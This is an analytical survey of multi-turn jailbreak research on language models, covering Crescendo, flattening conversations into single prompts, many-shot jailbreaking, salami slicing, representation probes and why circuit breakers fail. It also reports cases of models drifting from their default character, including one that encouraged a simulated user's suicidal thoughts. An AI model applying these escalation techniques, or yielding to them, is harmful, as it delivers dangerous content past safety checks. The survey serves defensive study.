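Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with the 537 successful conversations in the MHJ dataset. They combined the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, once in each of three fixed layouts, a method they call M2S. They sent these prompts to four models and replayed the original conversations on the same models. The table gives the percentage of original conversations and of single prompts that produced a harmful reply.

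| Model | Original conversation | Each layout alone, lowest to highest | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline range of 70.6% to 95.9% comes from the last column, where the flattened prompts get three tries and the original conversation gets one, so the flattened prompts have the advantage of repetition. Individually, the layouts beat the original in six of the 12 combinations of layout and model, but none did so on Llama-3-70B.

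The result also depends on the scoring. The judge rated each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and Ha and colleagues counted 0.25 or more as a success because that threshold best matched the verdicts of two human experts. If only a perfect score counts, an individual layout beats the original conversations in only two of the 12 combinations. On GPT-4o mini, the original conversations earned a perfect score 31.7% of the time, and the individual layouts between 15.6% and 22.9%. The flattened prompts drew out some harmful content about as often as the conversations did, but they were less likely to get the most harmful replies.

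Still, the attacks kept most of their strength when the conversation was flattened into a single prompt. Even the weakest layout worked 59% of the time. The flattened prompts didn't include the original model's replies, so the attacks can't have depended entirely on a model seeing its own earlier concessions. This is roughly what one would expect if an attack's success depends mostly on the content of the context, whether or not it arrives in steps. These results don't show whether the two versions look alike inside the model.

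The choice of starting material complicates this conclusion. Scale Labs included only jailbreaks that had worked, so Ha and colleagues started from wording that skilled people had already found, often by seeing how a model responded. The flattened prompts reuse that wording. The experiment shows that a successful conversation can often be compressed into one prompt, but not that the attacker could have written that prompt without having the conversation first.

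The same selection also puts the original conversations at a disadvantage, because people had adapted their messages to the replies of particular models. Ha and colleagues replayed those messages unchanged against other models, so a follow-up question might refer to something the new model had never written. A live attacker would have adjusted the question. And because the dataset contains no failed conversations, we can't use it to estimate how often an attack that failed as a conversation would succeed after flattening.

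*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024), an older study, found a clearer advantage for the conversation. It tested an attack that splits a harmful question into fragments. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack worked 35.06% of the time when all the fragments arrived together in one message, 44.52% when that single message was laid out to look like a conversation, and 52.70% in a real conversation. About half the difference therefore seems to come from how the text is arranged. But the attack doesn't escalate, since no fragment goes further than the last.

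For *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to compare single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Each attack disguises a request with a simple word code. They sent it once as a single prompt and once in pieces over several turns, using almost identical text. They tested 382 attacks across eight models and labeled the final replies by hand. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%. With so few attacks, the three-point gap could be chance.

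Individual models differed more than the averages suggest. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns and a third worked only as a single prompt. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 understood just 17% of the multi-turn versions, compared with 25% of the single prompts. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model had understood, average success rates rose to 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for multi-turn attacks. This wider gap is hard to interpret, since a model may have understood different attacks in each format.

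Chance could also explain some of the differences within a model. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, and models don't always give the same reply to the same prompt. If an attack had a 50% chance of working in either format, then half the time it would succeed in one and fail in the other, even though the format made no difference. The 382 attacks were spread over eight models, so each model faced about 48, and only a minority of those succeeded. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus may be based on a dozen or so successful attacks.

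The matched pairs rule out differences in topic and wording, and only the final reply in each version could count. With these controls, spreading an attack over several turns gave only a small advantage on average. But the study doesn't test gradual escalation, because its early messages only supply parts of the code and none is a request for a small concession.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

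A decisive experiment would use the same harmful goals, the same attacking model and the same judges throughout. It would also allow the same number of calls to the target, say ten per goal, and divide the attacks into three conditions:

- **Fresh retries:** the attacker sends ten single prompts, each in a new conversation, and never sees the replies.
- **Informed retries:** the attacker reads each reply and revises its prompt, but every new prompt opens a new conversation. The target has no record of its earlier refusals.
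- **Escalation in one context:** the attacker reads each reply and takes a slightly larger step in the same conversation, so the target sees everything that came before.

Suppose fresh retries achieved 30 of 100 attack goals, informed retries 45, and escalation 60. Repetition would account for the first 30, learning from refusals for the next 15, and keeping the conversation and building on it for the last 15. If informed retries also achieved 60, there would be no evidence that gradual escalation helped beyond giving the attacker information.

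If escalation did work best, a fourth condition would be useful, in which the attacker makes the full request on every turn of a single conversation, rewording it each time. Comparing this with escalation would show whether the small steps matter or whether any long conversation would work as well. Owiredu-Ashley's results are weak evidence that plain persistence may make a model more resistant, but the attacker in that study was too unreliable to settle the question.

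Even with the same number of calls, escalation would have fewer chances to succeed, because it spends its first few calls on harmless questions, while any fresh retry could succeed. A win for escalation would therefore be more convincing, since extra chances couldn't explain it. The judges should see each reply and the goal but not the condition, so that a suspicious history can't influence the score. They should also record how harmful each reply was, because Ha and colleagues' comparison changed when only the most harmful replies counted.

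The experiment would need a fair number of goals. With 159 goals, one run each and success rates near 50%, two conditions could differ by about 11 points by chance. Either comparing the conditions goal by goal or repeating each attack several times would reduce that uncertainty.

None of the studies described here runs all three conditions, though several cover part of the design. Gibbs and colleagues match the content but don't escalate. *Automating Deception* (2025) uses 1,500 scenarios that each escalate from a harmless pretext to a harmful request over five steps, and it tests models under both multi-turn and single-turn conditions. But comparing the two can't separate the effect of escalation from that of learning from refusals. Zhang and colleagues hold the calls and judges fixed, and they built their test bench so that other researchers can replace one part of an attack at a time.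 Adding fresh and informed retries to it would supply the missing comparison.

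## What changes inside a model as a conversation escalates?

Flattening tests the effect of a conversation only through the model's replies, but researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model computes the representation from the token and everything before it, so the same word has a different representation when different text precedes it. In the mug shop, "$17" after a question about scratched glaze has a different representation from "$17" after a demand for a discount.

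A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as harmfulness, from these numbers. Researchers run texts they have labeled harmful or harmless through the model, record the representations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new texts, the representations must contain information that separates the groups. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about harm. If most of the harmful texts were about chemistry and most of the harmless ones were about cooking, the probe might learn to detect chemistry.

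### The same answer after different histories

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used probes to study Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version that other researchers had hardened with a defense called circuit breakers. Two members of the team helped invent Crescendo.

They first built a probe for each model from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each a single request with its answer. The probes learned to classify every token of an answer as harmful or harmless. On tokens held back from training, the original model's probe was right 99.7% of the time and the hardened model's probe 99.9%.

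Next, the researchers carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand, because they and the automated judge sometimes disagreed about what counted as a success. One attack took four turns, starting with a question about the history of a war and ending with a question about how soldiers had made an improvised weapon, which the last message called only "them".

They then fed each attack's final harmful answer back to the model word for word, changing only how much of the conversation came before it. At k = 1, the model read just the last user message and the answer. At k = 2, it also read the previous exchange, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the answer's tokens that the probe flagged as harmful. In an invented example, if the probe flagged 160 of an answer's 200 tokens at k = 1 and 40 at k = 4, the share would fall from 80% to 20%.

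In both models, the share of tokens that looked harmful tended to fall as the history grew, usually most sharply between k = 1 and k = 2. The exception was an attack about modifying a firearm, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may have been too unlike the probe's training examples. With the full conversation in place, the answers looked more harmless than harmful, but far more of the tokens looked harmful when an open request for the same material replaced the conversation.

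Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model keeps complying because no single message in the attack is openly harmful, so the model's representations stay in the region associated with harmless text. On their account, the context contains everything needed for a harmful answer by the last turn, but the representations of that answer still resemble those of harmless text.

Because k counts backward from the end, the sharp early drop comes from adding the next-to-last exchange, when the attack is already close to its goal. The drop is therefore not evidence that the friendly opening has a special effect. The k = 1 condition also leaves out context that the last message may need. In one attack, that message asked for more detail on some numbered steps, which makes no sense without the earlier messages. Part of the drop may come from restoring what the message refers to. The comparison with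 an open request avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

Still, a large drop after one added exchange is better explained by a little context changing how the model interprets the answer than by small steps wearing the model down at a steady rate. Steady wear should make the share fall steadily too.

### Why circuit breakers don't carry over

Circuit breakers come from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Refusal training teaches a model to start its reply differently. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the reply if the model starts producing harmful content anyway. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text. For harmful text, they penalize the second copy by

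max(0, cos(r, r′))

where r is the frozen model's representation of the text and r′ is the second copy's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new representation away from the old one until they have nothing in common. For harmless text, the penalty is the distance between the two representations, which keeps the model's ordinary abilities intact. When the defense triggers, the model may produce nonsense. Bullwinkel and colleagues made one harmful request openly and got a few broken phrases followed by a long string of repeated characters.

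When Zou and colleagues first tested the defense on Llama-3-8B, the model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The average covers nine kinds of attack the model had not seen in training and one test with no attack. This result may be too favorable, since *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against models with this defense, using a stronger version of one type of attack.

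Crescendo was much less affected. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks against each model for each of ten harmful goals. Each attack had up to ten turns, plus ten chances to take back a message and try another. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one.

Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% slightly exaggerates the difference, because Crescendo also did better against the original model. Comparing the reductions is fairer. Circuit breakers eliminated about nine-tenths of the successful attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests, but only about a sixth of Crescendo's. Even this comparison is inexact, because the two studies used different goals and judges.

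The results for individual goals are even rougher. The success rate for one weapon-making goal fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, but the rates for six of the ten goals changed by less than ten percentage points, and one of those six went up. With 20 attempts per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 5%. Most aren't, so some attempts must be missing from the count.

This failure probably occurs because circuit breakers were designed on the assumption that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. Zou and colleagues therefore expected the defense to work against any attack. For models that already refuse well, they removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the same harmful answer has quite different representations after a Crescendo conversation and after an open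 request. If the defense reacts to the pattern that follows an open request, a Crescendo answer may never trigger it.

This explanation fits the evidence but isn't proven. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't push the representations back toward the harmful region to see whether the defense would trigger. They also analyzed only successful attacks. If the probe also classified the answers in failed Crescendo attacks as harmless, the shift couldn't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail.

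### Is the model bound by its earlier consent?

In a well-known psychological account, people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one because they want to remain consistent. Perhaps a model's small concessions make larger ones more likely in a similar way.

The idea goes back to *Compliance without pressure* (1966), in which Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they made a much larger request, for five or six men to spend two hours in the woman's home classifying her household products. Of the women first asked about soaps, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In a second experiment, they asked residents to put a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yard. Fewer than 20% agreed without an earlier request,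 compared with 76% of those first asked to display a three-inch version. Other small first requests, including a petition about keeping California beautiful, raised agreement to about 47%.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that these percentages include people who turned down the small request. About a third of the women asked about soap declined, and none of them later accepted the visit, so roughly four in five of those who answered the questions must have accepted it. Later researchers have found much weaker effects. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that nobody has obtained an effect as large as the original, and that when they repeated the experiment in 2003, it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

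Techniques that persuade people can also work on models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested principles of human persuasion in 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models. On average, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The most effective was commitment, in which a small request comes before the real one. The results don't show whether the model complies because it agreed earlier or because the earlier text makes the next step look ordinary, no matter who wrote it.

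Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a test that separates the two. Chat software marks which parts of the context came from the user and which from the model. The researchers put the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message, so the format no longer marked the replies as the model's. (Ha and colleagues, by contrast, left the replies out when they flattened conversations.) The share of answer tokens that looked harmful was nearly identical in both formats. When the hardened model wrote new answers to the five long messages, four of the answers still contained harmful content.

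Removing the signs that the model wrote the earlier replies made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that it is bound by its own consent. A weaker version of the idea fits this result, because a transcript inside one message still reads like an assistant making concessions, and a model may continue that pattern no matter who wrote it.

In another condition, Bullwinkel and colleagues masked the model's earlier replies so that the final answer could not draw on them. In some conversations, such as one about making an illegal drug, the answer then looked more harmful, so the replies had helped to make it look harmless. In others the masking changed little, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for making the answer look harmless. The content of a model's replies can evidently affect how harmful the final answer looks, even if it makes no difference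 who wrote them.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that agreeing to one request makes a model more likely to agree to the next. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 questions that each called for a critical opinion about a type of real institution. All nine were less likely to give the opinion if they had first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. In Palo Alto, even a small request for a different cause had made people more likely to agree. However, the neutral question wasn't a milder version of the critical one, so Jordan's study doesn't test gradual escalation.

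Jordan's main experiment reversed the order and began with an extreme version of the question, written so that the model would refuse. A model that simply tends to stay consistent should then refuse the milder version more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell as expected, from 24.7% to 1.7%, but Claude Opus 5's rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. Jordan thinks models do tend to stay consistent with their previous turn, but that the effect depends on how much the refusal ruled out. A model that refused only the extreme parts of a question can answer the milder version without contradicting itself.

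### What the probe may be misreading

The Microsoft findings depend on the probes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that these may detect something other than the model's representation of harm. They trained the probes only on single requests and answers. Many of the harmless examples came from ordinary instructional chats, so the probes might classify a polite, informative conversation as harmless wherever it was heading. A useful control would put an equally long but unrelated conversation before the same harmful answer. If the share of harmful-looking tokens also fell in that case, the probe would be responding to length or tone.

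The probes' near-perfect test scores don't settle this. Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to have split the data by token rather than by answer, so tokens from the same answer could end up in both the training and test sets. The hardened model was also an easy case, because its circuit-breaker training had already pushed apart its representations of the same two collections of text. All the detailed results come from five conversations and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

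Long contexts are a known problem for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training a probe for Google's Gemini models on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. But a better-designed probe trained only on short texts did almost as well on long ones, with an error rate of 2.53% compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't check whether theirs could do the same.

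A newer study seems to contradict their conclusion. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. They tested three models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, against Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average representation of harmless conversations from that of harmful ones, then measured how well a conversation's position along it separated harmful from harmless. The separation generally improved in later turns.

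Both studies could be right, because their methods differed. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the tokens of the answer, with probes trained on single-turn requests. Husieva and Alvarez read the end of the user's message, before the model replied, and their best direction came from whole conversations. A late Crescendo message might carry clear signs of harm in a form that a single-turn probe doesn't detect.

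The newer result has weaknesses too. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages in an attack are often more openly harmful. This would make them easier to separate from harmless messages, regardless of what the model understood. The harmful conversations were attacks, while the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so the direction may partly detect an attacker's style.

When Husieva and Alvarez compressed conversations into single user messages, harmful and harmless ones generally became harder to separate. This limits what we can conclude from the single-message test, because splitting a conversation into turns may affect how a model represents the user's message, even if it made little difference to the answers Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

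Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and it had little in common with the harmfulness direction. This fits an earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues, which Husieva and Alvarez describe, that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. But Husieva and Alvarez only observed correlations, and didn't test whether changing either representation would change the model's behavior.

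### Moving away from the default character

A conversation can also change the character a model adopts. Training gives chat models a default character, the helpful assistant, but they can play many others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how far three open models move from this default: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

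Lu and colleagues asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average representation while it answered 240 questions in each role. They did the same for the model's default behavior. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the default to get the Assistant Axis, a direction with the ordinary assistant at one end and characters like hermits and ghosts toward the other.

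Shifting a model's representations along the axis also changes its behavior. Lu and colleagues used single prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona, which worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. When they pushed the representations toward the assistant end, harmful answers became significantly less common.

To see how far models move from their default character during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of chat, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to their default character while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was attacking them. The therapy result may be related to the Claude models' weaker performance in long conversations about self-harm, but the study didn't test Claude.

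The model seems to take a position on the axis that suits the latest user message, rather than moving a little further with each message as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 means perfect prediction), but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it was, the message should predict the movement better than that. A long conversation can still lead the model far from where it started, because each user message depends on what came before.

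Requests for explanations and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Crescendo attacks often consist of such requests, so movement along this axis probably isn't the main reason they work. This is a guess, because the four kinds of chat Lu and colleagues studied did not include Crescendo. Coding sessions may not always be stable either. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared the behavior of 23 models after long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some.

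Moving away from the default makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play one of the 275 roles in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation, and the role itself also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

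That experiment moved the model in one step, so the evidence about gradual movement comes from a few conversations. In one, Llama gradually moved away from its default character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. It didn't encourage them when Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping its representations within their normal range.

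The movement can also reverse. In another conversation, Qwen gave unethical advice after being prompted to play a broker of inside information. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and Qwen's representations returned to the assistant range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

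## How can small pieces of context add up to a sudden change in behavior?

A model's behavior can change suddenly even if the pressure on it grows by the same amount every turn. Suppose a model reads exchanges in which an assistant grants a small favor, and such exchanges are 1.8 times as common in transcripts where the assistant ends up complying as in transcripts where it holds firm. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each exchange multiplies the odds of compliance (the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing) by 1.8. This adds about 0.6 to the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds.

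In an invented example, a model's log-odds of complying start at −6, a 0.25% chance, and every turn adds 0.6. The log-odds reach −3 after five turns (about 5%), 0 after ten (50%) and +3 after fifteen (about 95%). The first turn raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points and the tenth by almost 15, although both add the same amount of evidence. Someone who stopped testing after five turns would still see the model refuse about 19 times in 20.

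Accumulating evidence, unlike mere repetition, makes the model more likely to comply in each reply than in the one before.

### Fitting the curve to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B. They call the resulting probability a belief, which needn't mean that the language model holds opinions. After N examples of some behavior, the log-odds that the model will continue it are

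b + g × N^(1 − a)

where b is the starting point (the prior), g is the strength of the evidence, and a makes later examples count for less. All three come from fitting the formula to data. The model becomes more likely than not to show the behavior at

N* = (−b / g)^(1/(1 − a))

If a is 0, every example counts equally, as in the invented case above. If a is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N. If the model starts from −6 and the first example is worth 0.6, it needs 100 examples to reach 50% and 225 to reach 95%. The hundredth example adds only 0.03. But for any a between 0 and 1, the total grows without limit, so the discount delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

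The main experiments used five sets of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Each set matched a character, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Before the test question, the model read up to 128 other questions from the same set, formatted as chat turns and answered in character. As the number of these examples grew, the probability that the model would answer the test question in character changed slowly, then quickly, then leveled off.

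Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's representations toward or away from the character, much as Lu and colleagues did along the Assistant Axis. In their formula, a push of a given strength adds a constant to the log-odds. As predicted, pushing shifted the whole curve, so the model needed fewer or more examples to change. The same push therefore changes the model's behavior a lot near the crossover but hardly at all far from it.

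Predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five sets. But Bigelow and colleagues left out particular strengths of push, not longer contexts, so the formula had already been fitted to contexts of every length. The result therefore doesn't show that the formula could predict the fifteenth turn of a conversation from the first ten. High correlations are also easier to get when many of the values are near 100%, as they were here. Predicting the crossover points is a harder test, and the correlation there was still 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

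Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came closer to a real forecast, using very small models trained on artificial data. They fitted four kinds of curve to the first 5% of each series and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had the lowest average error, 4.9%, while the others ranged from 6.2% to 11.4%. When they fitted the curves to all the data, the four did about equally well, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a model updates on its context in the way the Bayesian formula describes.

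The persona questions also differ greatly from an attack. Answering "yes" to an unpleasant statement is a smaller step than helping with a dangerous task, and the examples don't become more extreme as they accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random contexts for each length, so behavior in a single conversation might switch much more abruptly than the average curve, or at a different point.

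### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Evidence can accumulate within a single prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds the real question at the end, and sends it all at once. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that this failed completely on Claude 2.0 with five fake exchanges and worked consistently with 256. They had shuffled the exchanges into random order, so the dialogue didn't escalate, and the model itself hadn't complied with any earlier request.

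Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the work for general readers, attributes the effect to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Harmless tasks improved with more examples along the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues describe it as a power law:

average of −log P = C × n^(−s) + K

where P is the probability of the harmful reply, n is the number of examples, s is the speed of learning, and C and K are constants. Ordinary safety training made the harmful reply less likely at the start but didn't reduce s. Training on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, had the same limitation.

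In the log-odds example, if safety training lowers the starting point from −6 to −9 and each turn still adds 0.6, the model reaches 50% after fifteen turns instead of ten. If the starting point stayed at −6, halving the evidence in each turn would delay this to twenty turns, and removing the evidence entirely would prevent it. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training and found a pattern like the first case: the training had lowered the prior for harmful behavior but had not made that behavior harder to learn from examples.

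Later work shows that training can reduce the speed too. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. The curve became much flatter, and on some test sets it stopped falling. The fine-tuned model resisted almost every attack at the longest lengths tested, usually 48 examples. The length of the training attacks may explain the difference from the 2024 result. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as those they tested. The 2025 study couldn't test hundreds of examples because the model's context window was too small.

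Two results from Claude 2.0 are hard to explain by the number of examples alone. First, when all the fake exchanges were about discrimination, they didn't help the attack on a question about deception, but a mixture of other topics did. Narrow examples may be evidence only for a narrow change in behavior. Second, with 205 examples in the prompt, the attack worked 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%, but short warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, so a little text can evidently outweigh two hundred examples.

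Newer models still respond to accumulated examples, but less abruptly. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested seven models that accept both images and text. In the text version of the attack, GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 10.8% of the time with no examples, 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. In log-odds, the first four examples added 1.2 and the next eight added only 0.8. The study's simplest formula weights every example equally, so these figures better fit the discounted version, in which each added example counts for less. Averaging over requests of unequal difficulty could also flatten the curve.

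The same study tested whether spreading the examples over separate turns matters. On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight harmful examples in one prompt succeeded between 53% and 59% of the time, depending on whether they used text, images or both. The same number spread over a conversation succeeded between 47% and 54% of the time. Spreading them out didn't help and may have slightly lowered the success rate. However, the attacker didn't adapt to the model's replies, so the comparison leaves out what may be the main benefit of a conversation.

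Examples of safe behavior had the opposite effect. When only two of the eight text examples were harmful, GPT-5.4's rate was 12.2%, barely above its rate with no examples. The theory is harder to apply to gradual escalation, because the opening turns of such an attack usually contain neither refusals nor harmful answers, and the theory doesn't specify whether to count them as examples of safe or harmful behavior.

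Evidence in the context may not fully explain the change in behavior. *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding harmful examples did not consistently raise attack success on newer open models, and *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that long harmless text can itself weaken refusals.

### A theorem about steps that each pass the check

In the belief model, a long, harmless-looking stretch of conversation can end in one harmful reply. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another kind of accumulation, in which each reply adds a little harm. The name comes from a type of fraud in which someone repeatedly transfers sums too small to notice.

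Their theorem gives every conversation a harm score, which starts at zero. The harm added by a prompt is the score after the model's reply minus the score before it. The model refuses a prompt only if the added harm would exceed a threshold T. Suppose that, for some fixed τ > 0 and some first prompt, the attacker can always find a next prompt that adds more than τ but less than T. The attacker can then push the harm score past any level h.

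An attacker can pass the target h by taking n steps, where n is greater than h/τ. Each step adds more than the minimum τ, so the total exceeds n × τ, which is more than h. The model never refuses, because each step adds less than the threshold T. If T is 1, τ is 0.2 and h is 10, the attacker needs at most 51 steps.

The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call it a conceptual framework and don't claim that it describes real conversations.

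It assumes that refusal depends only on the harm added by the latest prompt. That is roughly true of a simple filter that reads one message at a time, but a chat model reads the whole transcript. If the model refused whenever the total harm would exceed a limit, the attacker could never get past that limit, no matter how small the steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also propose a defense that audits the queries together, which would break the assumption in this way.

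Zhang, Wang and colleagues' evidence that models judge only the latest prompt comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old and small model. They ran ten-turn attacks on 50 harmful goals and examined one attention head that earlier research had linked to safety. An attention head is a component that controls how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. In 96% of the attacks, this head gave more weight per token to the last query than to any earlier one. But it might do the same in ordinary conversations, where the last message is usually the one to answer, and they report no such comparison. They also found that the model's representations stayed out of the region associated with refusal throughout the attacks, but this would be expected whenever the model didn't refuse, whatever the reason.

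The theorem also assumes that a further step of at least τ is always available. Suppose the mug shop's owner blocks any request that would lower the price by more than a dollar, and a customer asks for fifty cents off each time. Seven requests bring a $20.40 mug below $17. After forty, the mug costs forty cents, and another fifty cents off would push the price below zero, so the total discount can't pass $20.40. Harm may be limited in the same way, since an answer that already contains every dangerous detail leaves none to add. A harm score with a maximum, such as the 1-to-10 scale used in the paper's own experiments, can't satisfy the assumption.

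This limit offers little protection if the dangerous level comes well before it, as the $17 mug shows. An attacker needs only enough steps to reach a particular goal.

Steps may also shrink. If the first adds 1 unit of harm, the second 0.5, the third 0.25, and so on, the total after ten steps is 1.998 and it never reaches 2. The theorem doesn't apply here because the steps have no fixed minimum τ, even though the attacker can always take another step and every step adds some harm. Whether the total has a limit depends on how fast the steps shrink. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes every level, though it needs more than 12,000 steps to pass 10. The discount in the belief model shrinks steps in this slower way.

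The attack Zhang, Wang and colleagues built on this idea works well by their measure, but its success doesn't confirm the theorem. Against GPT-4o, a ten-turn script succeeded on 90.4% of 520 harmful goals, compared with 58.3% for Crescendo. A five-turn script succeeded on 86.9%, so doubling the length added only 3.5 points. The experiments show that a few steps are often enough, but they don't test whether harm can keep growing over a long conversation. The success rates also depend on one model's judgments.

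### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More* that a model's drift from its instructions reaches an equilibrium, where the forces raising and lowering it balance, rather than continuing to grow over a conversation. They measured drift as the difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task.

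In a hypothetical conversation, each turn adds 2 units of drift, but half of the existing drift disappears before the next turn. Starting from zero, drift rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and it never passes 4. The pressure is the same each turn, but the net increase in drift halves each time.

Dongre and colleagues looked for this pattern in two kinds of task. In one, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to write three bullet points in an academic tone within a word limit, while the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes, such as a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. In both tasks, drift fluctuated within a limited range and did not grow steadily.

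In the customer conversations, reminders that restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average drift by between 6% and 12%. A model judge's ratings of how well the replies fit the customer's goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Drift sometimes resumed later. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the results don't support the claim that reminders reliably lower it.

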